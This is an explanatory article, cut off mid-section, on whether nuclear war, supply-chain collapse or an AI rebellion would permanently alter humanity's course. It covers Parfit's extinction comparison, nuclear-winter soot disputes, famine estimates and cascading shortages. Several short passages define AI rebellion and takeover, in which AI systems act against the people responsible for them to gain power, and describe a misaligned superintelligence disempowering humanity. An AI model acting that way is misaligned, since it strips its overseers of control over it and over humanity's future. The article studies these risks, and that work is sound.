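# Whether nuclear war, supply-chain collapse or an AI rebellion would change humanity's long-term course

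## When does a catastrophe count as changing humanity's long-term course?

A global catastrophe is an event, or a chain of events, that kills hundreds of millions of people or does comparable damage worldwide. Nuclear war is the most familiar candidate, but others include a collapse of the supply chains that bring food, fuel and electricity to industrial societies, and a rebellion by artificial intelligence (AI) systems against the people responsible for them. Philosophers and risk analysts ask both how much immediate harm such an event would do and whether it would alter humanity's future over thousands or millions of years. A war might kill most people alive, yet the world some centuries later might look much as it would have without the war. A seizure of power, by contrast, might permanently determine how society is organized without killing anyone.

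### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone is very much greater.

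Parfit based his answer on the future that extinction would prevent, rather than on the number of deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the first step kills some 7.9 billion and the second a further 80 million, so the first step is 99 times larger by deaths alone. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were compressed into a day, five thousand years of civilisation would last about 0.4 seconds. Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness of future people. Others care little about total happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would object that extinction prevents the highest achievements, which would come in later centuries.

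The argument depends on the easily missed premise that the surviving 1% go on to have a long future. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper that disputes the astronomical value of preventing extinction, makes this premise explicit by retelling Parfit's story so that recovery from the 99% war takes centuries. Five centuries out of a billion years is one part in two million, so on that assumption the war would barely affect the long run.

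Suppose instead that recovery is uncertain. Let *F* be the value of the long future, and let *p* be the chance that survivors of the 99% war regain all of it rather than none. If we ignore the immediate deaths and assume that peace secures *F*, the expected value is *F* under peace, *pF* after the war, and zero after extinction. Going from peace to the war loses (1 − *p*)*F*, and going from the war to extinction loses *pF*. At *p* = 0.9, the second loss is nine times the first, which fits Parfit's view. At *p* = 0.5, the two are equal. At *p* = 0.1, the first loss is nine times the second, because the war has already eliminated 90% of the future's expected value.

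People's judgements seem to depend on what they imagine happening after the catastrophe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave British participants a version in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of people. Of the 213 people in the control group who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the second step, from 80% dead to extinction, to be the larger. The share was 50% in a group that read a short text saying that humanity, unless extinct, could recover and have a long future, and 77% in a group whose text also described that future as better than today in every way. American participants showed the same pattern at lower levels (19%, 39% and 67%). The text mentioned recovery and the length of the future together, so the results do not separate their effects, and no group read that the survivors would fail to recover.

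More recent surveys asked people about extinction itself. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two thirds of their American participants and 70% of their Chinese participants called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome, and most of the rest were neutral. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Even so, the Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth of eight public issues, just behind law and order.

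### The courses that civilisation could take

Judging whether a catastrophe has changed humanity's course requires a description of the possible courses. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines a long-term trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist, and sorts the possible trajectories into four classes.

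On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. This includes the full range of United Nations population projections for 2100, from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm civilisation, after which people may die out, live without farming or industry, farm without industry, or rebuild both. On a technological transformation trajectory, a breakthrough, perhaps in AI, biotechnology or the assembly of materials atom by atom, fundamentally changes civilisation. On an astronomical trajectory, civilisation expands beyond its home planet.

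These classes overlap. A technological breakthrough can end in catastrophe or open the way to other planets, and a successful AI rebellion would be both a catastrophe and a technological transformation. Baum and colleagues also doubt that the status quo can last. The warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they think the present pace of technological and social change makes some major transformation likely relatively soon. A catastrophe should therefore be compared with the course the world would otherwise have taken, which may have included upheavals of its own.

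Baum and colleagues' taxonomy defines "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the current human population, including one led by machines that people built. A society of AI systems that had taken control from the people who built them would therefore still count as human civilisation. The lasting loss of human influence over civilisation's course, even if people survive, needs a separate term, permanent disempowerment.

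### Repair, delay, a new course, extinction

Over the long term, a catastrophe can have four outcomes: the survivors repair the damage, they return to the old path after a delay, civilisation permanently takes a different path, or humanity goes extinct.

Delay is the hardest of these to classify. Baum and colleagues compare a growth curve that doubles with each unit of time, 2<sup>*t*</sup>, with one that runs *n* units late, 2<sup>*t*−*n*</sup>. If growth meets a fixed ceiling, such as the number of habitable planets within reach, both curves reach the same level and the effect of the delay fades. The late curve stays below the other if growth never stops, or if it stops or ends in a crash at a fixed date. A delay of three doublings leaves civilisation at an eighth of the size it would otherwise have had.

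The harm done by a delay also depends on how civilisation grows. Baum and colleagues give a geometric reason to doubt that expansion through space would be exponential, because a civilisation spreading at a constant top speed fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. If civilisation doubled every century until a fixed deadline, a thousand-year delay would lose it ten doublings, or 99.9% of its final size. If it expanded as a sphere for a billion years, the same delay would reduce its final volume by about three millionths. A delay would therefore be almost as bad as extinction under exponential growth, but hardly different from full recovery under spherical expansion. Baum and colleagues expect that recovering from a catastrophe would probably delay the settlement of space, but they leave open how much that would lower civilisation's long-run path.

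The timing of other dangers matters too. Many writers on extinction, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so. A setback could lengthen that period or postpone its worst dangers.

A lasting change of course, or civilisational transformation, is one that does not fade as people repair the damage. It can be partial. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on long-term priorities, describes a hypothetical world in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world state, which would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. The world state would preserve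 95% of the future's value, compared with an expected 99% without it. The 5% loss is far from drastic, but it counts as a lasting change because rebuilding could not reverse it.

Extinction may be difficult to reach. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Tonn and MacGregor, which worked through a series of disasters, one after another, and found that extinction is hard to reach without a single decisive event. Baum and colleagues find this reasoning compelling, though they grant that unprecedented catastrophes are difficult to assess. Extinction can also come late. A remnant on a remote island could last for many generations before dying out from a natural disaster, exhausted resources or internal strife. Nobody could be sure in the first year after a catastrophe which of the four outcomes was under way.

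### Basic terms

Discussions of these outcomes use a small vocabulary, and much confusion comes from letting one term stand in for another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisational collapse | A large and lasting loss, across most of the world, of the industry, institutions and trade that support present populations | Factories and power grids stop on every continent and stay idle for decades |
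| Recovery | The return of industrial technology after a collapse | Descendants of the survivors again make steel and run electric grids, under governments unlike today's |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become | A worldwide totalitarian regime takes hold and nobody ever escapes it |
| Lock-in | A state in which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution has become practically impossible to reverse | A world government adopts founding rules that no later generation can amend |
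| Conditional loss | The share of humanity's long-run prospects that one should expect to lose if a given catastrophe happens | A war has a 10% chance of ending all those prospects and a 90% chance of leaving them whole: the conditional loss is 10% |
| Risk factor | An event that does little permanent damage itself but raises the chance of another event that does | A war ends cooperation between states on dangerous technology |

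Recovery is narrower than the *p* in Parfit's comparison, which stood for regaining the whole future. An industrial society that re-emerges under a permanent tyranny has recovered by the table's definition but has still lost much of what it might have become. Existential catastrophe requires neither collapse nor extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims that disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. Lock-in can preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones.

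Conditional loss allows these cases to be compared on one scale. In the all-or-nothing version of Parfit's war, it equals 1 − *p*. The imagined world state has a conditional loss of 5% because every future under it is 5% worse. Models of long-run risk weight each danger by combining its conditional loss with its probability.

### Necessary, probable and welcome transformations

The sentence "nuclear war would transform civilisation" can express two claims. The stronger is that every nuclear war, however small, would necessarily change humanity's long-term course. One plausible counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and an essay on nuclear war from the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, quotes a passage that provides one. According to the passage, civilisation withstood the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War and could readily withstand a few more. Larger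 numbers would seriously test its ability to cope, according to the same passage, and if global civilisation failed, humanity's long-term viability would be at stake.

The weaker claim is that a nuclear war would probably, rather than certainly, transform civilisation. A single example can't prove or disprove this, so assessing it requires estimates of how large the war would be, how many people would survive and what they would manage to rebuild. A catastrophe can matter a great deal even if neither claim is true of it, for example if it has a 10% chance of causing permanent ruin.

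Some definitions guarantee that a catastrophe changes humanity's long-term course. "Supply-chain collapse" does so if it means that industry never returns. In an AI rebellion, AI systems act against the people responsible for them to gain or keep power, and they may fail. An AI takeover is a rebellion that succeeds and leaves AI systems in control of the decisions that shape the future. It changes the long-term course by definition only if one adds that people can never regain control. It is more informative to start from the first event, such as the rebellion, and ask how often the permanent outcome would follow.

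Baum and colleagues attempt this for the loss of industry. Assuming that agriculture survives or returns, they tentatively sketch industry as about as likely to return as to be lost forever. On those odds, if a 99% war ended industry everywhere and the long future depended on its return, Parfit's two steps would be roughly equal. They conclude that extinction risks may not be categorically more important than very large catastrophes that stop short of extinction. But they drew their probability curves by hand, so the curves give better reason to doubt that recovery is assured than to accept any particular value of *p*.

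A transformation can also be for the better. Baum and colleagues observe that highly capable AI might solve many of civilisation's problems or cause mass destruction. Either would change the long-term course. A disaster might conceivably frighten its survivors into building institutions that make later centuries safer, so its conditional loss could even be negative. Which changes count as improvements depends partly on ethics. On a view that gives most weight to preventing suffering, humanity's survival and growth could be bad if they greatly increased suffering.

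### What each pathway destroys first

A severe pandemic kills people but leaves buildings and equipment intact, including libraries, tools and power stations. Survivors have more equipment per head than before, but too few workers to run it. Baum and colleagues cite research in which a pandemic disrupts the labour supply enough to cause major food shortages. Nuclear war, supply-chain collapse and an AI rebellion begin with other losses.

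Nuclear war first destroys cities in the countries under attack, along with factories, hospitals and many of the people who know how to run them. Fires then lift smoke into the stratosphere. Researchers call the amount of smoke the soot injection and measure it in teragrams (millions of tonnes). The smoke could cool and darken the Earth's surface for years, a condition called nuclear winter, and harvests could fail even in countries that were not attacked.

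A supply-chain collapse first interrupts the flow of goods and power. On the first day, the pumps, mills and tractors may all still work, and the people who operate them may be unharmed. But most people rely on others for food and water, so a long interruption becomes deadly. Researchers use the term "loss of industry" for the extreme scenario, in which electricity and the industries that depend on it stop over most of the world. Much then depends on whether people can restart the system before stocks run out and idle equipment decays.

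An AI rebellion would first threaten human control. The AI systems might kill vast numbers of people, or they might leave cities, harvests and power stations intact. In the latter case, rebuilding, the central problem after a nuclear war, would do little to reverse the takeover. People would have to regain the power to make decisions, possibly against systems more capable than themselves.

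## How many people could a nuclear war kill, and why do estimates differ?

Estimates of the deaths from a nuclear war run from tens of millions to more than five billion. They differ partly because they are for wars of different sizes, such as a hundred bombs or four thousand, but scientists also disagree about the effects of the same war. Suppose India and Pakistan each dropped fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. One group estimated that the explosions would kill about 27 million people, and that the cooling that followed, combined with a halt to the food trade, would leave 255 million without food two years later. Another group simulated the same hundred bombs and found no nuclear winter.

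A nuclear war would kill people through a chain of events in which detonations set cities on fire, soot from the fires cools the climate, and the cooling causes famine. Scientists disagree most about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

### Blast, burns and fallout

A nuclear explosion releases heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat burns people and ignites material kilometres away. The shock wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires, for example by breaking gas lines, as it did at Hiroshima. A bomb that explodes on or near the ground also lifts pulverised debris into its cloud, and highly radioactive debris falls within 24 hours as local fallout. A bomb that explodes high enough lifts no large debris and causes little local fallout, so how many people radiation kills depends heavily on the height the attacker chooses.

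The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, compares these causes of death in the abstract for *Drell Lecture 2026*, a talk at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He writes that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many as the explosions, which would approach the population of the planet. Toon thinks scientists can compute the deaths from blast, burns and prompt radiation fairly easily, but that the environmental deaths, which are part of his largest estimate, are hard to predict.

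### How large a war to assume

Every estimate starts from a guess about what political and military leaders would do. The US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence on the environmental effects of nuclear war. The committee that did the work published its report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), in June 2025. It proposed four scenarios for future research:

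- a large exchange between major nuclear powers, with 2,000 warheads
- a moderate exchange, with 400 warheads
- a small exchange between regional nuclear powers, with 150 warheads
- a single detonation

The National Academies committee assumed that a country would fire only half its stockpile and keep the rest for defence against other states. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. The committee also wanted military experts to work out a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, because a wheat field around a missile silo burns differently from a city. It warned that the real number of detonations in any of the four cases could be much higher or lower.

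The committee gave no death toll for any of these wars. It ran no models of its own and didn't connect its scenarios to particular outcomes, and its mandate excluded radioactive fallout. It mainly reviewed what scientists know about each step from the use of nuclear weapons to the effects on society. It judged that they understand how the climate behaves fairly well, but know much less about how leaders would use the weapons, how modern cities would burn, how ecosystems would respond to sudden cooling and how societies would cope. The urban fires of the Second World War may be a poor guide to modern ones, since building materials have changed. Nobody knows how well firefighters could work after a nuclear attack, or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

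According to the committee, uncertainty can only grow along the chain, because each step starts from the uncertain result of the previous one. A crop model's results, for example, depend on the temperature, which depends on the amount of soot, which depends on the fires, which depend on the targets. The committee recommended that research groups run different models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. Toon writes that no federal agency has yet set up a research programme.

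### From burning cities to soot

One can write the soot injection as a product of five quantities:

soot injection = burned area × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of burned fuel × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their errors. If each of the five quantities could be half or twice its best estimate, the product could be up to 32 times too high or too low. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, but the typical error would still be a factor of almost five in either direction.

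How high soot rises matters because rain removes it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, whereas in the stratosphere it can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which heat the surrounding air, and the air rises and carries them higher. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues argued that strong subtropical sunshine would lift smoke from Indian and Pakistani cities high into the stratosphere. They concluded that a hundred Hiroshima-size bombs, with less than 0.03% of the explosive yield of the world's arsenal, could cool the climate for years.

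*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) sets out the inputs behind this result and the rival one. Both calculations assume a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, each about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

Toon, Robock and colleagues assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima, or 1,300 square kilometres in total. They estimated the fuel from population density and data on buildings in richer countries, halving the building figures for the developing world. After subtracting 20% for soot that rain would wash out, they got about 5 Tg of soot. The fires would therefore have to produce 6.25 Tg, or 4.8 kilograms per square metre burned. If, for illustration, 2% of the fuel became soot, each square metre would need 240 kilograms of fuel. That much fuel implies a dense city, though it is within the range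 of estimates for wartime Hamburg, 120 to 470 kilograms.

In a 2014 climate simulation, Michael Mills and colleagues placed these 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, a height they based on the smoke from Hamburg and from a Canadian wildfire in 2001. Within a couple of weeks, 60% to 70% of the soot, or roughly 3 to 3.5 Tg, rose into the stratosphere. The "5 Tg" figure therefore refers to the amount of soot at the start of the simulation.

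In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fire itself to find out how high the soot would rise. Their target was a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had data on its buildings and vegetation and partly because the laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city. They modelled an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, which Robock and colleagues later calculated to hold an average of 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

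A hundred such areas contain about 91 Tg of fuel. The Los Alamos fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, or about 4% of the fuel's mass. The team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which exaggerates the soot per kilogram burned. Most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. Applying that percentage to all the soot leaves about 0.8 Tg.

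| | Toon, Robock and colleagues | Los Alamos team |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1,300 km² burned | 10,000 km² simulated |
| Fuel per square metre | 240 kg (if 2% becomes soot) | 9.1 kg |
| Share burned × soot per unit of burned fuel | 2% (illustrative) | 4% (derived from the result) |
| Soot produced | 6.25 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Share that escapes early removal by rain | 80% | 22% |
| Soot left in the air | 5 Tg | 0.8 Tg |

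The two teams reported their results differently, so the table uses the share of soot that escapes early rain as a stand-in for the share that reaches the stratosphere. The first calculation leaves about six times as much soot in the air as the second. It starts with only 1.7 times as much soot, but the share that escapes the rain, which depends on how high the soot rises, is 3.6 times as large.

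Both groups used the same climate model, so the model doesn't explain their disagreement. When the Los Alamos team placed 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, as Mills had done, it found similar cooling. When it used the soot from its own fire simulation, significant effects on global temperature ended within five years and were strongest in the far north. Mills and colleagues had found the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years, growing seasons up to 40 days shorter in the second to fifth years, and effects that could last more than two decades.

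### The dispute over the fires

Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had not simulated the worst case, a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air. By one standard criterion, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Robock's group estimated that the 13 square kilometres around the simulated Los Alamos explosion held only 1.4 kilograms per square metre. All the Indian and Pakistani urban areas in their own study held more than ten times as much fuel as the Atlanta suburb. They also objected that the simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for many hours. Their other objection was that the simulated air was dry and stable. Moist air can form storm clouds above a fire, which lift smoke further. Wildfires in British Columbia sent smoke into the stratosphere that way in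 2017.

The Los Alamos team expected weaker fires because it judged from satellite images that cities in India and Pakistan are mainly concrete, whereas Hiroshima's buildings were largely wooden. Rubble from collapsed concrete buildings can cut off a fire's oxygen and leave it smouldering, surrounded by a ring of stronger fires that cannot merge into a firestorm. Nagasaki had no firestorm either, probably because of its uneven terrain. In 2019, the team responded to the objection about fuel with two more simulations, one with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the threshold for a firestorm, and one with 720, near the top of Toon's range.

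Geography also counts against the higher estimate. The stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan, compared with about 11 over Hamburg, so smoke must rise further to reach it. Hess points out that the storm clouds that help to lift soot can also wash it out.

In a third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also a weapons laboratory, used a different fire model. They simulated individual fire plumes and fed their soot into a global climate model. According to the news site ZME Science, they found little or no effect on the climate if the bombs started fires only in suburbs, but a global cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C if dense urban areas burned. This suggests that both camps could be roughly right about the places they modelled. A war aimed at city centres would be closer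 to the dense case than to the Los Alamos suburb, unless rubble kept much of the fuel from burning. Laboratory measurements could reduce the uncertainty, but Toon writes that nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

Some critics attribute the disagreement to who employs the scientists. The historian Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally criticised those findings. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, called him a "propagandizer" and stressed the uncertainties. Ross argues that the laboratories stand to gain from a policy that keeps a first strike possible, and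 he faults their scientists for not working with civilian colleagues.

Ross grants that the civilian scientists also had political aims and that their critics are often right about the uncertainties. His argument gives readers a reason to check each group's choices, such as assuming a suburban target or a firestorm in every city, but they can't use it to work out how much of a concrete city would burn. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, also found marked cooling from dense urban fires, which fits the pattern poorly. The Academies' committee largely avoided endorsing either side.

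In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly commissioned another review, by an independent scientific panel, of the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale. Ross reports that the study, the UN's first on the subject since 1988, should appear in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained. The panel was still working in November 2026, according to the introduction to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an international organisation of scientists.

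### From cooling to famine

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They assumed six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and used a climate model to calculate temperature, rainfall and sunlight for the years after the war. They then used a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat under those conditions, and a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. From these results, they calculated how many people each country could feed.

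The table shows their results for a middle case, in which people eat half the grain that would otherwise go to livestock and animals eat the rest.

| Soot | Bombs on urban targets | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years | Share of world population (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
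| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked. In the smallest case, farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C and the world's crops yield about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, farmland cools by up to 14.8 °C and crops yield around 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the last ice age was about 5 °C colder than today on average. The cooling peaks within a year or two and lasts more than ten years.

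The death tolls depend on assumptions about what people would do. One is that countries would stop all food trade and use up their stored food in the first year. Another is that in the second year, each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to keep them alive and active, and give the rest nothing.

Most of the 255 million deaths in the smallest case result from the assumption that food trade would stop. Xia and colleagues calculated that if trade had stopped in 2010 with no war and no cooling, domestic harvests could have supported only 94.8% of people, leaving about 350 million without food. With 5 Tg of soot and half the animal feed diverted to people, the world would have 13.5% more food calories available than in 2010. People would starve because the food would be in other countries. Whether trade would stop after a limited war depends on supply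 chains as much as climate.

Sharing food could save many lives even after much larger wars. If people ate all the crops they now feed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food evenly around the world, everyone could survive the 47 Tg case, where the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. Xia and colleagues don't expect such equal sharing, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew enough for all. At 150 Tg, even ending all household waste would save only about 260 million people.

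The model assumes that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, move their fields or build greenhouses, and that nobody produces food from seaweed, mushrooms or bacteria. Including these adaptations would lower the tolls if people could organise them in time. But the model also assumes that farmers keep their fuel, fertiliser, machinery and irrigation water. The crop model ignores killing frosts, the loss of pollinators, ultraviolet radiation and radioactive contamination, any of which could make harvests worse. The researchers also didn't subtract people killed by the explosions from the number needing food.

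The dispute over soot therefore matters most for estimates of smaller wars. If the Los Alamos team is right about the hundred bombs, the cooling would be slight, and most deaths would come from the explosions, fallout and disruption to trade. Its 2018 simulations did not cover a war between superpowers. If the 150 Tg estimate for such a war were too high by the same factor of six, the correct figure would be about 25 Tg, close to the amount that leaves 1.4 billion people without food in Xia's model. This is only a rough guide, because larger fires might well loft soot differently, but it suggests that famine could still be the main cause of death after a superpower war.

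The 150 Tg case also assumes 4,400 weapons on urban targets, more than twice the 2,000 warheads in the Academies' largest scenario. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 of the same size would produce about 68 Tg, or less if some hit silos or bases away from cities.

### Ultraviolet radiation

Soot in the stratosphere also harms the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. The soot heats the surrounding air, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Mills and colleagues found global ozone losses of 20% to 25% after the war that produces 5 Tg of soot. In 2025 another team also included the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, and found a loss of about 40%, with about 80% over the Arctic.

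The health effects are smaller than one might expect from these figures. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the relation between ultraviolet exposure and skin cancer, and the world's population in 2000, to estimate deaths after the 5 Tg war. It estimates 5,300 to 9,800 additional deaths from skin cancer in the first 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. The later deaths occur because a few years of exposure raise a person's risk for life.

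In the 150 Tg case, they found about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths than normal in the first 15 years. At first, thick soot blocks ultraviolet light along with the rest of the sunlight. As the soot clears, ozone losses reach about 75%, and six to ten years after the war the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

Xu and colleagues assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before and left out deaths from war and famine. Even their highest figure is a tiny fraction of the 255 million people who would be without food in the same 5 Tg war. The more serious danger may be to crops and animals. Nobody has yet quantified that effect, and it could come in the years when harvests were starting to recover.

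### Survivors and the chance of extinction

In Xia's 150 Tg case, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model still have food after two years. Subtracting those killed by the explosions would leave about a billion, so about 85% of humanity would have died. That is a larger loss than any in recorded history but smaller than the 99% in Parfit's comparison.

Survival rates would vary by country. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population would survive. Food supplies in the United States, Russia and China would fall by about 99%, because cooling would do the most harm in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Australia would do much better. Without trade, wheat would provide almost half of its calories, and in the simulations the cooler weather there either helps spring wheat or harms it only slightly. New Zealand would also suffer less than most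 countries. In all four of the Academies' scenarios, the detonations are in the Northern Hemisphere. If a war followed that pattern, Australia and New Zealand would probably escape direct attack.

Neither Australia nor New Zealand would be safe from the consequences. Xia and colleagues expect refugees to arrive from Asia and elsewhere. Their estimate for Australia applies a spring wheat model to all wheat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself, assumes a complete end to trade, even with Australia. Imported fuel and machine parts would then run short along with food. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which explores diets of foods that could still be produced after a war that released 150 Tg of soot, lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties.

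Those who take extinction seriously point to the size of the climate shock. Toon describes the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species, as physically similar but more extreme. The National Academies committee also mentions that soot on snow and disturbed ocean currents could set off long-lasting ice age conditions. Growing ice sheets would reflect more sunlight and cool the Earth further, so the cold could outlast the soot.

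But extinction would require virtually everyone to die, everywhere people live, or too few to survive to sustain a population. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, concludes that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause this directly. Radioactive contamination would be worst near the places attacked, and the cooling, though severe, would be strongest in the first few years. People can also fish, store food, move and change what they grow, unlike the species that died with the dinosaurs. According to the review, some researchers think human populations would survive even an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs.

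None of this shows that the survivors would last, let alone rebuild an industrial society. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also expect that a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. The judgement applies to today's arsenals, which hold about 12,500 warheads. The world had more than 70,000 in the 1980s, and a new arms race could lead to a war larger than any in Xia's table.

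## Could a failure of supply chains end industrial civilisation?

In the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, most of the people who starved did so because countries had stopped trading food. Trade can also break down without a nuclear war. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, tanker traffic almost stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil trade. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil from the Persian Gulf, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Fuel was scarce and expensive, but industrial civilisation was still running.

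The blockade mainly interrupted the flow of oil. Most of the world's wells, refineries and tankers survived, so oil could move again once ships could pass safely. Pandemics and embargoes also usually interrupt supply without destroying the capacity to produce things. A catastrophe that destroys this capacity is harder to reverse. A government can lift an embargo in a day, but large power transformers, which grids need to carry power over long distances, take 12 to 24 months to make, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers et al., 2023). Manufacturers often customise them, so a spare from one grid may not fit another. Refineries and chip plants take years to build, and new staff take years to train.

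A long interruption can gradually become a loss of capacity, because idle machines decay, companies go bankrupt and skilled workers find other jobs.

### How a shortage spreads

The damage from a shortage depends largely on whether buyers can replace what they have lost. Suppose gas producers sell $5 worth of gas to fertiliser makers, who sell $15 worth of fertiliser to farmers, who grow $100 worth of food. The gas supply then falls by 10%, or 50 cents' worth.

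If the fertiliser makers can buy the missing gas elsewhere at three times the price, they pay $1.50 for it instead of 50 cents. Farmers grow as much food as before, and it costs $1 more to produce. But if there is no other gas, and each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, fertiliser production falls by 10%, and so does the harvest. The economy then loses $10 worth of food because it lacks 50 cents' worth of gas.

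Most real industries fall between these cases. In Moersdorf and colleagues' statistical model of world farming, for example, wheat fields that get no added nitrogen yield 45% less than those that get the most, so farmers would still harvest some wheat without it.

Stocks delay the effects of a shortage, and they last much longer when the shortage is small. A factory with 30 days of gas in storage can cover a 10% shortfall for 300 days, but a complete cut-off for only 30. Companies tend to keep stocks low because storage is expensive. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues.

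Some industries also depend on each other. Power stations need fuel, and many need water for cooling, while refineries and waterworks pumps need electricity. Without communications and electronic payments, companies struggle to order spare parts or pay for fuel.

This mutual dependence can make a shortage grow. Suppose a country generates all its power from gas, and half the power goes to homes and half to industry, including the gas producers. Gas output then falls by 10%, and so does power output. If the government keeps homes fully supplied, industry gets 20% less power. If gas output then falls in step with the power that producers receive, it drops to 20% below normal, then 40%, then 80%, at which point there is too little power even for the homes. The government could hold the loss at 10% by supplying the gas producers first.

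Linked networks can serve large populations more efficiently, but they also increase the risk that one failure will cause others, according to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a failure will not necessarily spread just because systems are connected. Spare equipment, alternative suppliers, emergency institutions and technical experts can contain a failure.

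### How economies coped with recent interruptions

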